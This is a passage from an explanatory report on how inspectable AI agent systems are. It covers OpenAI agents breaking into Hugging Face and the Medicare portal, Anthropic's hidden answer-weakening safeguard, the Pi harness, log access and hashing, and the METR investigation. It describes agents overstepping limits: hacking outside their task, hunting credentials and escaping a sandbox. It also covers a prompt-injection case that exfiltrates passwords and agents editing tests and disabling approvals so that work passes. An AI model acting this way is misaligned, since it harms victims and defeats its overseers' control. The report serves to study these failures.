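OpenAI's notice was easy to miss because it was emailed at 2:42 in the morning to an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff found it about a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 89 days after the agent's visit. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

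The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent read non-public files and wrote a small test file, but investigators found no sign that it had reached personal records. The delay was long but the hourly harm was low, so the formula gives a low total. The more serious risk was that someone with worse intentions might have found the flaw during the 89 days it stayed open. The agency also had to go through its own logs to confirm that the agent had done only what OpenAI described, because it had no other way to check.

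OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said real-time monitoring had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

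That comparison may be too favourable. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* describes a New South Wales case that OpenAI made public at about the same time, in which the access took place in June. If both reports concern the same case, the 48 hours began at discovery, after the access had gone unnoticed for months.

Information Age quotes a message in which the government agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. After a breach, an organisation may want time to repair the damage before others hear about it, but the delay also keeps the information from others with the same flaw.

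OpenAI has also kept quiet without being asked to. Nolan (2026) reported another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, and said OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story.

Looking back through old records is expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data, according to Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. The company had notified more than 100 organisations and expected to find others. A developer has to pay for the search even if it finds nothing. Anthropic checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar access to Australian government sites and found none.

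### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguards

In June 2026 the system card for Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, the technical document that accompanies a release, stated that the company would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and limit how effective the answers were, without telling users when this happened. A customer who had read the system card knew about the policy but couldn't tell which answers it had affected.

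After an outcry among users, Anthropic reversed the decision within days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. Anthropic said an invisible one could target requests more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests, and users would see the switch every time. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

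Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a broad, hastily built visible filter might have blocked many more harmless requests. But counting false alarms leaves out the extra checking that secrecy created for everyone else. Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions and the safeguard weakens two of the answers. If the safeguard is visible, the researcher repeats those two questions with another model, which might take ten minutes. If it is hidden, the researcher has to check all 200 answers, which takes almost 17 hours at five minutes each. A researcher whose answers were all unaffected would have to do the same work to be sure.

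Hidden behaviour is a worse problem in agents because each step builds on earlier ones. If a weakened answer led an agent to choose a poor experiment, the action record would show an ordinary reply followed by an ordinary decision. An engineer looking for the fault would probably blame the model's ability or the instructions. Replaying the recorded answers would reproduce the bad decision but would not reveal the cause.

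The reversal made the limits visible but did not remove them. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. It is unclear how many answers the hidden version affected in its few days of use, or how much time anyone lost because of them.

### Separating hiding from scale, speed and weak security

It would be easy to add up all these costs and blame hidden behaviour for the total. Much of the total had other causes:

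| Cost | What hiding contributed | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning text | Unknown software flaws, exposed credentials and reduced safeguards |
| Nine days before OpenAI recognised its agents | Each company held only part of the evidence | Earlier warnings that staff did not escalate |
| Reading 17,600 actions | Little, beyond the need to recover some of the logs | The number of actions and the speed of the agents |
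| Gaps and missing times in the transcripts | Nearly everything, because the system had not kept the information | Container restarts during very long runs |
| Fifty-five days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare access | No live alert | The volume of agent runs to search |
| Twenty-nine more days before it told the agency | Nearly everything | Possibly time spent checking the facts |
| Doubt about Fable 5's answers | Everything | Nothing |

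This division is a judgement and could change as more evidence appears. The problems most clearly caused by hiding are those where somebody had the information and did not pass it on, or where a system could easily have stored it and didn't. Recording the time of each action takes a few bytes, but reconstructing the times afterwards took skilled people part of a visit.

Most of the Hugging Face case is less clear. OpenAI already had transcripts showing the agents' intentions but had not read them. Inspectability depends partly on how much effort it takes to find something out, so millions of unread pages can fail the test just as a locked file does. The remedy is different, though. Running existing monitors on the evaluation might have shortened those nine days, but publishing more logs would not have.

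Inspection is less useful when an attack moves quickly. The agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several of them in under 13 hours, so a clear report the next morning would have come too late. Stronger isolation would have prevented the attack even if nobody could read the agents' records. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody at the company knew about and that reading the sandbox's settings would not have revealed.

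Visible warnings can also fail to produce a response. OpenAI's team had seen signs of trouble in May, and the June alert reached the right people. Services Australia took five days after receiving the email to confirm the flaw and switch off the portal. The formula's "hours undetected" should therefore include the time between detection and action, which better visibility may do little to shorten.

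But adding up known incidents may also understate the harm from hidden behaviour, because the total leaves out failures that nobody has discovered.

Only a controlled comparison could properly separate these causes. Researchers could plant the same faults in two copies of an agent system that differed only in what an outsider could see, and measure how long people took to notice each fault, explain it and decide which precautions to take. None of the investigations above makes such a comparison. The experiments on record design in earlier sections come closer, but they measure how much evidence was recovered rather than how much money was saved.

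The shop owner can still make a rough decision from the invented example, in which inspectability saved $5,120 on one failure. Better records and a clearer summary costing $100 a month would pay for themselves if such a fault occurred at least once every 51 months. If the refund tool already refused duplicate payments, savings on other faults would have to cover the $100 a month.

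## Does open source make an agent system inspectable and worth trusting?

The shop owner might try to avoid these costs by choosing a more open agent. Suppose one supplier builds its agent on public source code but keeps no logs, while another keeps its code secret but gives customers a complete log of every run. Only the second supplier could show what happened to order 1187, because source code describes what a harness does in general and doesn't record what an agent did in a particular run.

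### Five kinds of openness

A supplier that calls its agent "open" may be referring to the harness code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), the format of the agent's records, or users' access to their own data. It may also be referring to the project's governance, meaning who decides on changes and whether outsiders can follow and influence those decisions.

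| What is open | State | Actions | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | How the harness builds the context, including the text it inserts, but not the context of a particular run | What the harness records and what it skips, but not what an agent did | Which checks exist outside the model, but not the limits on a key at an outside service |
| Model weights | All of the reasoning text, for anyone who runs the model on their own computers | Nothing about past runs, though an engineer can run the same model again later | Nothing |
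| Record format | What each stored message or summary means | What each entry means, and which fields are missing | Approvals, if the format has a field for them |
| The user's own data | Memories and past conversations, as far as the product exports them | The record of the user's own runs | Settings and past approvals, if the export includes them |
| Governance | Notice of changes to prompts and memory | Who can change what the software logs | Who can change the default permissions, and how the project handles reports of flaws |

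Nobody can read a model's billions of weights and work out what it will do, so open weights don't allow the kind of inspection that open code does. Their main benefit is control. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers receives all of its reasoning text, knows which version gave an answer and can run that version again years later.

Even so, the weights reveal little about how an agent will behave without its harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 12% with Cursor, a commercial one. That is equivalent to one solved task against six, so luck may explain part of the gap. The paper also cites a preliminary OpenAI finding that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold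 in one evaluation when the production harness and prompt replaced the research setup. Gertler and colleagues want developers to publish which model ran in which harness, with which settings. They found no AI law that requires such a record.

Most real systems are open in some ways and closed in others:

| System | State | Actions | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi with a Claude or GPT model | The prompt, the user's instructions and the conversation, but not the provider's full reasoning text | A session file on the user's disk, unless the user turned saving off | Whatever the user's account can do |
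| Pi with an open-weight model on the user's own computer | The same, plus the model's reasoning text | The same | The same |
| Claude Code, a closed product with readable logs | The conversation, tool results and notes, but not the reasoning | A text file on the user's disk, until the harness deletes it | The settings and the classifier's written criteria, but the criteria don't settle its verdicts |
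| ChatGPT's agent mode, as researchers tested it in mid-2026 | What the product displays | What the product displays | No settings for its remote browser |

An open-source agent can run without leaving a record. Pi's *Sessions* describes a `--no-session` option that saves nothing. After such a run, someone could read every line of the harness and still not know what the agent had done. Claude Code's transcript, by contrast, would show the owner both refunds, even though Anthropic keeps the harness code closed.

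The owner still couldn't tell from a closed product's log what the harness had left out, which was also the problem with Copilot's audit log. An engineer could look for such a gap in open-source logging code, but can only test a closed product from outside.

### What a Pi user can read

Pi is the strongest argument for an open harness. Zechner wrote it because other harnesses inserted text that he couldn't see. He also objected that Claude Code's system prompt and tools changed with every release, which altered the model's behaviour and broke his routines. In August 2025 he posted about cchistory, a tool for tracking those changes. He called a Claude Code sub-agent "a black box within a black box", although Anthropic has since let users reopen finished sub-agents.

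Pi's original system prompt has fewer than 20 lines. Pi gives the model four tools, which read, write and edit files and run shell commands. The prompt and tool descriptions together take up less than 1,000 tokens, under a quarter of the length of Claude Code's system prompt alone in Anthropic's simulation. Pi then adds the user's own instruction files. A user can read all of this in a few minutes and replace any of it.

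Zechner left several common features out of Pi, partly because they hide things. Pi has no built-in planning mode, so the agent writes its plan to an ordinary file that the user can open and edit. It also has no built-in support for connecting outside tools through MCP. One popular MCP server adds 21 tool descriptions, totaling 13,700 tokens, to the context whether or not the agent uses the tools.

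This simplicity doesn't seem to have made Pi much less capable. Zechner reports in *Building pi in a World of Slop* (2026) that Pi reached sixth place on a Terminal-Bench leaderboard. That is one test with the models of the time, but it suggests that a harness can do well without thousands of tokens of instructions.

Pi's run records are as accessible as its prompt. Pi's *Session File Format* documents how the harness stores each run, so anyone can write a program to analyse one. The Claude Code user whose scripts broke when Anthropic changed the tool's verbose output had no such document. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, Zechner also publishes the sessions in which he works on Pi, so outsiders can read both the code and part of the record of how an agent helped write it.

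### Isolation in place of permission prompts

Pi never asks for approval before it runs a command. It can read any file and run any command that its user could. Zechner considers the checks in other products mostly "security theater". He argues that once an agent can write and run code, only cutting off its network access would reliably stop it from leaking data, and that doing so would make the agent mostly useless.

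In Anthropic's test, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command, which partly supports him. But auto mode blocked most of those commands, so a check that gives no guarantee can still prevent much of the harm.

Pi's users are supposed to isolate the agent instead. Pi's documentation describes four methods and warns about what each leaves exposed. The simplest is to run Pi inside a Docker container, a closed-off environment that contains only the files the user puts there. If the user shares a folder with the container and allows changes, Pi can still alter the real files in that folder. Every program in the container can also read any key the user passes into it. Another method, Gondolin, keeps Pi on the user's computer and runs only its built-in tools inside a small virtual machine. Extensions that add their own tools can still act on the computer directly, and keys stored as environment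 variables can still reach the virtual machine.

This design makes Pi's permissions easy to describe, because the agent can do whatever its user account or container can do. An inspector doesn't need to interpret allow-lists or predict a classifier's decisions. For many users, though, that access will be far more than a task needs.

Isolation also wouldn't have protected the shop, because an agent in a container with its payment key could still refund $5,000. Gertler and colleagues explain that sandboxes and permissions fail separately, since a properly isolated program can still do something unauthorised inside its sandbox, and an approval rule can't contain a program that has escaped. Anthropic's security documentation likewise describes one of Claude Code's approvals as "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

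Reading the record doesn't replace either kind of protection. According to Pi's safety guide, watching the transcript and reviewing changes "do not create a security boundary". For example, a user can watch the agent send a file to a stranger, but watching doesn't stop the stranger from receiving it.

### What TRACE found by recording the whole context

An open harness lets researchers run experiments that would be difficult on a commercial product. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a tool that runs the open harness Pi under controlled conditions. It logs the complete context before each model call, the exact request sent to the provider, every tool call and any change to the agent's files. It uses one fixed version of Pi and turns off the automatic loading of instructions, skills and extensions on the researcher's computer.

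Hagar used TRACE to test whether an agent's memory of its user changes the sources it cites. The agent answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, and its search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Nine came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Except in control runs, the harness placed one of nine short memories about the user in a hidden message before the question. The experiment covered six models from OpenAI and Anthropic and repeated each combination ten times, producing 3,000 answers.

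A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. For GPT-6 Luna and a right-leaning publisher, the likelihood rose from 8% to 58%. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The matching memory for a Democrat had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the memory's content mattered, not just its presence.

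Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised citations of the misleading articles by 6.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 24% of its answers without the memory and 54% with it. The three OpenAI models never cited them. A citation puts an article in front of the reader even when the answer doesn't endorse it.

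These results are useful because Hagar could trace them to a single sentence. The paired runs used the same question, the same articles in the same order and the same harness, and the log records the text the harness sent. With a commercial assistant, an outsider could add a memory and compare the answers, but might not be able to tell whether the product had retrieved the memory, reworded it or changed the search results.

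The models were closed, so the experiment can't show why Opus 5.5 reacted to the distrust memory when OpenAI's models did not. TRACE records the model name that the provider reports, but can't verify that the provider ran that model. Hagar warns that the findings may not hold for commercial products, whose memories build up over many conversations. TRACE is therefore strong evidence about a harness that few voters use, but gives only a reason to suspect similar behaviour in the products that many voters use.

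### Code that can be read and code that someone has read

Public code helps only if somebody reads it. OpenCode is open source, but Zechner found that under some conditions it removed tool results that he thought the model still needed. A rule like that could remove the shop's payment confirmation from the context, just as a closed harness could. An engineer who knew to look could find the rule in OpenCode's source, but most users would notice only that the agent sometimes failed to use earlier information.

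Agent Safehouse's *Pi Coding Agent* analyzes Pi's source code and lists the files where Pi keeps its access keys, settings and session history. But an analysis like this describes one version. According to *Pi Coding Agent Review*, Pi released version 0.84.2 on 14 August 2026 and has been changing quickly. By September, Hagar was using 0.85.1.

Pi's code was also public while it contained a serious flaw. Corgea's *Pi Agent*, a security notice, reports that Pi loaded extensions from a project's folder without approval. Extensions are programs, so a user who opened a stranger's project in Pi could have unknowingly run the stranger's code. Version 0.79.0 fixed this by asking users whether they trust the project.

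Open code may have made the flaw easier to find, and it makes the fix easier to check. But Korman found the gap in Copilot's audit log by testing the product, without access to Microsoft's code. Reading code and testing a running system reveal different faults, and someone has to do each.

The running code may also differ from the code the project publishes. Pi's agent can write an extension for itself and load it during a session. Gertler and colleagues describe how a series of such changes could weaken control. An agent might edit a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then give a new tool permission to change files, then turn off the approval requirement for that tool. Each change might look minor on its own. To see the pattern, an inspector needs a record of changes to the harness as well as of the agent's actions.

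Reviewers' time is limited too. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source assistant that people control through chat, contains Pi (Ronacher, 2026). After OpenClaw became popular, its agents began sending poor-quality bug reports and proposed code changes to the Pi project. Zechner responded by automatically closing each newcomer's first proposal and asking for a short explanation in the person's own words. Most agents never came back to read the request. He has also temporarily closed the project's public issue list when he needed a break. Popularity brings an open project more potential reviewers, but it can also make useful reports harder to find.

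This makes governance important. Zechner describes his way of running open-source projects as "dictatorial" and invites anyone who disagrees to fork Pi, that is, to copy the code and develop it separately. In May 2026 the project moved to Earendil Works, which now publishes its packages. Users can read every change that Zechner or Earendil makes, but they have no right to a say in it. The option to fork gives a team of engineers real power, but it doesn't help the shop owner, who couldn't maintain a separate version.

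### Skills and tools written by strangers

*Clawed and Dangerous*, the review by Chen and colleagues, uses "open" to mean that outsiders can extend an agent with their own tools, rather than that its source code is public. It counts Claude Code as open in this sense, so its findings apply to both closed and open-source harnesses.

Skills are a common type of extension. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A harmful skill can mislead the model through its text or do damage directly through its code. It often runs with the same access as the agent, and its source may be public without anyone having reviewed it.

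Chen and colleagues identify three weak points in research on these systems: the supply chain through which tools and skills reach the agent, the integrity of the agent's memory, and day-to-day operation after installation. Of the 12 proposed defences they compared, eleven control what happens when the agent calls a tool, but only one addresses where the tool came from and none explicitly protects stored memory. None of the ten benchmarks they reviewed tests whether an operator can withdraw an agent's access or how quickly a system recovers from an attack. The review covers work up to March 2026 and only one person classified the papers, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

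An example in the review shows why public source code wouldn't close these gaps. A developer asks an agent to summarise reports about a software project, and one report contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads the developer's cloud password file and sends the contents to an outside address. Chen and colleagues trace the loss to three failures besides the hidden text:

- Nobody had limited the agent to the project's folder.
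- Nobody had checked the origin of the tool that sent the data.
- The log listed each action separately, with nothing to connect the password file to the outgoing message.

All three could happen with a harness whose code is entirely public.

Reviewing a tool once isn't enough either, because a tool can change after someone approves it and still be trusted. Gertler and colleagues call this a rug-pull attack. Users can reduce this risk by installing a fixed version and reviewing each update, much as Hagar fixed the version of Pi.

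Pi's online catalogue warns users to review the source of third-party packages before installing them. The same warning appears beside zigai's *Pi Trust* (2026), an extension that automatically approves Pi's prompt to trust a project. Installing it removes the protection that Pi 0.79.0 added. The package is 1.7 kilobytes, so a programmer could read it in a minute or two, and its description states what it does. A larger package that depends on dozens of others could take days to review, and few users would spend that long.

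Ronacher asks his agent to write many of the skills he would otherwise download, and deletes those he no longer needs. He doesn't have to trust a stranger for these skills, but fewer people will read a skill that exists on only one computer, and its user may not read it either. Zechner warns that teams that let agents write most of their code can stop reading it, and that the agents often write the tests as well. He recommends that people read every line of critical code.

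### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Open weights can also help people investigate an agent. They helped Hugging Face after the July 2026 attack, when the safety filters of commercial models blocked its logs. The company said the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running the analysis on its own computers also kept the attack data, including the credentials in the logs, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident happens.

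In this case, the openness of the investigator's tool mattered, not the openness of the agents under investigation. An investigator who relies on a hosted model can read only what the provider's filters allow. Running GLM-5.2 locally removed that obstacle, but an open-weight model's analysis can still be wrong, so an investigator has to check its conclusions against the log.

Not everyone has the hardware to run a large model. Under the disclosure, one commenter asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for organisations that can't afford powerful servers. Another replied that four Spark desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2. The shop owner would probably have to pay a specialist.

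Hugging Face said its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers. The filters that blocked its analysis also block criminals using the same models. Attackers can run open-weight models too, so both they and defenders benefit from working without filters. Providers could instead give verified incident responders wider access, but someone would have to verify them quickly during an attack.

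### When trust is warranted

Openness makes some checks possible, but trust depends on whether anyone carries them out and what happens next. It is reasonable to trust a claim about an agent when:

1. The claim is specific enough to check.
2. Someone has both the means and a motive to check it.
3. A failed check has consequences for whoever made the claim.

"The agent can't refund more than $100 without approval" meets the first condition because an engineer can test it with a single request, whereas no test could prove "Our agent is transparent" wrong. Buyers may have to ask suppliers for such testable claims. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. One said that companies usually list everything a product can do and very rarely what it can't do. Another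 wanted to fix the problem of users not knowing a tool's limits.

The builders had different checks in mind. One wanted open models, open code and everything else needed to reproduce the results, which would suit engineers because they can use it. Another expected users to say "prove it" and want evidence that the system works. The shop owner is like those users, and would learn more from a month of test refunds that match the payment company's list than from the source code.

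People often think about inspecting a system too late. The "catch-22" in the title refers to one builder's observation that transparency is essential for trust in the long run, but customers first want to know whether a system works at all. Another builder said that developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected". By then the run is over, and if the software didn't keep a log, nobody can recover one.

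This small study covered people at one company, all of whom had built such systems. It shows how they think about transparency but doesn't test whether their customers think the same way, or whether making a system more open leads to warranted trust. Still, the pattern matches what happened at OpenAI, which had monitoring software but did not run it on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

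Open-source projects can face weaker consequences than commercial ones. Pi uses the MIT licence, which excludes liability, so the owner couldn't claim the lost $140 from its developers. A supplier with a closed product could accept that liability in a contract. But Microsoft had paying customers and still planned not to tell them about the gap in Copilot's log, so a commercial relationship doesn't guarantee that a company will face consequences for a failed check.

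The payment company shows that trust doesn't require public code. The owner has never seen its software, but can compare its list of refunds with the bank statement every month. Both the shop and its customers would notice missing money, and a payment company that kept losing it would lose business. An agent supplier could earn trust in a similar way by giving the owner a log to compare with the payment company's list, and by agreeing to pay for any refund that is on the list but not in the log. The owner should ask for both before the agent starts work, while the supplier still wants the contract and the log can cover every refund.

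## Who should see the records, and what reasons are there to withhold them?

A log complete enough to settle the double refund would also contain customers' names and addresses, the text of their emails, the supplier's instructions to the agent and perhaps a password that a tool printed by accident. The owner needs much of this. The customers and the supplier have reasons to keep parts of it private, but a company that has made a mistake may use the same reasons as an excuse to withhold the records.

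### Seven readers

| Reader | What they need | What they usually get |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What the agent did on their behalf, and what they can still undo | Whatever the screen displays, or a transcript file if the agent runs on their computer |
| The company that deploys the agent | The full record of its own runs, with approvals and permissions | What the supplier's product exports, without the model's full reasoning |
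| The harness maker | Errors, software versions and the steps before a fault | Nearly everything if it hosts the agent, and little if customers run it themselves |
| The model provider | Signs of misuse or of a fault in the model | All the text that passes through its servers, including the reasoning |
| A harmed third party | What the agent did to its systems, whose agent it was and whether it has stopped | Its own logs, and a notice if somebody sends one |
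| An outside investigator | The complete record, the people involved and a way to rerun the models | What the company agrees to share |
| A regulator | Evidence of whether a company broke a rule | Reports that the law requires, and more where the law lets it demand them |

Access to the records mostly depends on who runs the computers. If a supplier hosts a shop's agent, the supplier's staff can read every customer's email, even though they only need to when something breaks. The shop's owner, who has to answer to those customers, may see only a daily summary.

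Third parties harmed by an agent usually get the least access to its records. By the time OpenAI realised that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the victim had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At first, a victim needs to know only when the agent acted, which accounts and addresses it used, which files it opened, which passwords it took, if any, and who to call. A company can provide this information without revealing the system prompt or the model's reasoning, so most arguments for secrecy don't apply to it.

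Outside investigators need the most access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The group acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR is asking for much of what developers guard most closely.

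### Personal data and the risk of theft

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, to keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, to erase it on request. By default, an agent's log works against these requirements because it keeps whatever the agent happens to read. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, doesn't override them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, repeats that data-protection law continues to apply.

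The right to erasure limits what a company can keep, but it has exceptions, including for data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The facts that matter most in the shop, such as the time, order number, amount and approval, fill a few lines and reveal little about the customer. The emails are more sensitive, because a customer might explain that they are returning a product after a diagnosis. A harness can store the list of actions separately and keep it for years, while keeping the emails for only weeks. But a hidden instruction would be in the emails, so nobody could look for one after they were deleted.

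Logs are also a target for theft, because an intruder who copies an agent's log gets everything the agent read in one place, and possibly the keys it used. In the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents first searched for Hugging Face credentials to try to read other runs of the same test. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep passwords out of logs and to avoid having one supplier hold the full logs of thousands of shops, but it doesn't justify refusing an owner a copy of their own shop's log.

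### Copying the model and helping attackers

Providers have a commercial reason to hide reasoning text. Competitors can use it for distillation, which means training their own model on another model's output. The concern is well founded. In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models trained on the reasoning of its larger model R1, and they were much better at mathematics than before that training.

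But someone copying a model wants many thousands of examples, while the shop owner wants the reasoning before two refunds. A provider could check the owner's identity, release the reasoning for that one run and limit how often any customer can ask. This would take staff, and a determined competitor might open many accounts and invent disputes. Still, the provider would release far less text than if every answer came with its reasoning.

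The argument also covers only what the model wrote, so it gives no reason to hide times, approvals or permissions. It doesn't fully explain why OpenAI's compaction encrypts tool results along with the model's own text. The confirmation of the shop's first refund, for example, came from the payment company, so a competitor would learn nothing about OpenAI's model by reading it.

Publishing records can also help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A log of a break-in may contain a working attack on a flaw that other organisations still have. That justifies delaying publication until they can fix the flaw, but the reason weakens once a fix is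 out. It is also not necessarily a reason to keep the information from the victim. Microsoft could have told customers about the gap in Copilot's audit log after it had closed the flaw, when no attacker could have used the information.

### What the usual remedies give up

Most companies that share records at all share them in part.

An automatic filter that redacts sensitive passages may miss a name or remove the one amount that an auditor needs. Readers also can't tell whether a deletion is harmless or just convenient for whoever made it. It helps to label each gap, for example as "customer's address", and to let somebody independent read the full text. Reviewers at METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and assessed the company's decisions about what to remove.

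Role-based access shows each person only the records their job requires. In the shop, a support worker might see the list of actions, an engineer the emails behind one disputed order, and the accountant only the hashes. This limits the damage from a careless employee. However, the company that holds the log assigns the roles, and an outsider who has been harmed doesn't have one.

Retention limits reduce what a thief can take and what a company has to search when a customer asks for erasure. They also destroy evidence of anything that people discover late. A 30-day limit, for example, would have deleted the evidence of the Medicare access before OpenAI's review found it.

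A company can also let investigators read everything on its own premises but not take copies. This protects secrets best, but nobody else can repeat the analysis, and the public has to trust the investigators.

### What a hash can prove after the text is gone

Storing a hash in place of the text looks like a way to satisfy both the auditor and the customer. Suppose the shop's log contains these lines, and a hash chain with an outside witness protects them:

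- 10:02, refund, order 1187, $140, hash of the customer's email: A
- 15:40, refund, order 1187, $140, hash of the customer's email: B

The emails are in a separate folder. When the customer asks the shop to erase them, the owner does so but keeps the log. The chain still passes its check because it covers the hashes and not the emails. An auditor can therefore show that both refunds are in the original log and that nobody has changed the lines since the witness stored the latest hash.

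If hashes A and B are the same, the agent acted twice on identical text, which would point to a message delivered twice or a retry. If they differ, the agent had received a new message by the afternoon. If the customer kept a copy of the first email, the auditor can hash it, and if the result is A, the copy matches the original exactly. If nobody has a copy, the auditor can't find out what the customer asked for or whether the email contained a planted instruction, and an engineer can't replay the run.

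A hash of a short or predictable text may also give the text away. Anyone can compute the function, so anyone can try every likely answer. The toy function from the section on records multiplies a starting value of 1 by 31, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the owner erases the amount of a refund but leaves its hash, 171. The shop's website lists five prices:

| Price | Calculation | Hash |
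|---|---|---|
| $30 | 31 + 30 | 61 |
| $60 | 31 + 60 | 91 |
| $90 | 31 + 90 | 121 |
| $140 | 31 + 140 | 171 |
| $200 | 31 + 200 | 231 |

If a system deletes a record but keeps its hash, an attacker may still recover the content by hashing guesses until one matches, without having to reverse the hash function. A century has about 36,500 possible dates of birth, which an ordinary computer can hash in well under a second. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second could try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. A reply of "yes" or a standard complaint form with one blank is also easy to guess, though a long, personal email is not. Under the GDPR, data that someone can link back to a person by using additional information still counts as personal data, so keeping a guessable hash may not count as erasure.

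The usual fix is a salt, a random number that the software mixes into each hash and stores with the text. In the toy version, the salt replaces the starting value of 1. With a salt of 527, the $140 refund gives 31 × 527 + 140 = 16,477, so the hash is 477. A $30 refund with a salt of 337 also gives 477, so someone with only the hash can't tell which amount was refunded. When the customer asks for erasure, the owner deletes both the text and the salt.

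The salt also removes some of the proof. Two identical emails now have different hashes, so the auditor can't tell a repeated message from a new one. Once the salt is gone, nobody can check the customer's copy either, unless the customer received the salt along with a receipt. If the software instead used one secret key for every entry, held by the shop's accountant, both checks would still work and outsiders couldn't guess what the emails said. But the accountant could, and the shop would have to trust them not to.

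### The terms at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of outsiders reading agent records inside a developer's offices. Wijk and colleagues published its terms along with their findings.

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations also ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. None of these was in scope, and neither were OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

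OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the earlier message boards and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators took no payment apart from free model time.

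OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except the scope and terms of their work. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and the investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. One of the marked redactions concerns how the unreleased model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

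### What the investigators and their critics think

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They praise OpenAI for involving them early, for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and for the openness of its staff.

One of them, Cotra (2026), has since argued more generally in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She thinks that talk of auditors "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, better access alone won't be enough, because even a well-informed evaluator would still be giving an opinion that readers couldn't check.

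Critics focused on OpenAI's control. US Senator Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote in a letter of 9 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked whether the company had refused the investigators anything and whether they had received the logs for the whole operation. Others objected that an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle, since the company decides whom to invite next time. Some of them want an equivalent of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate.

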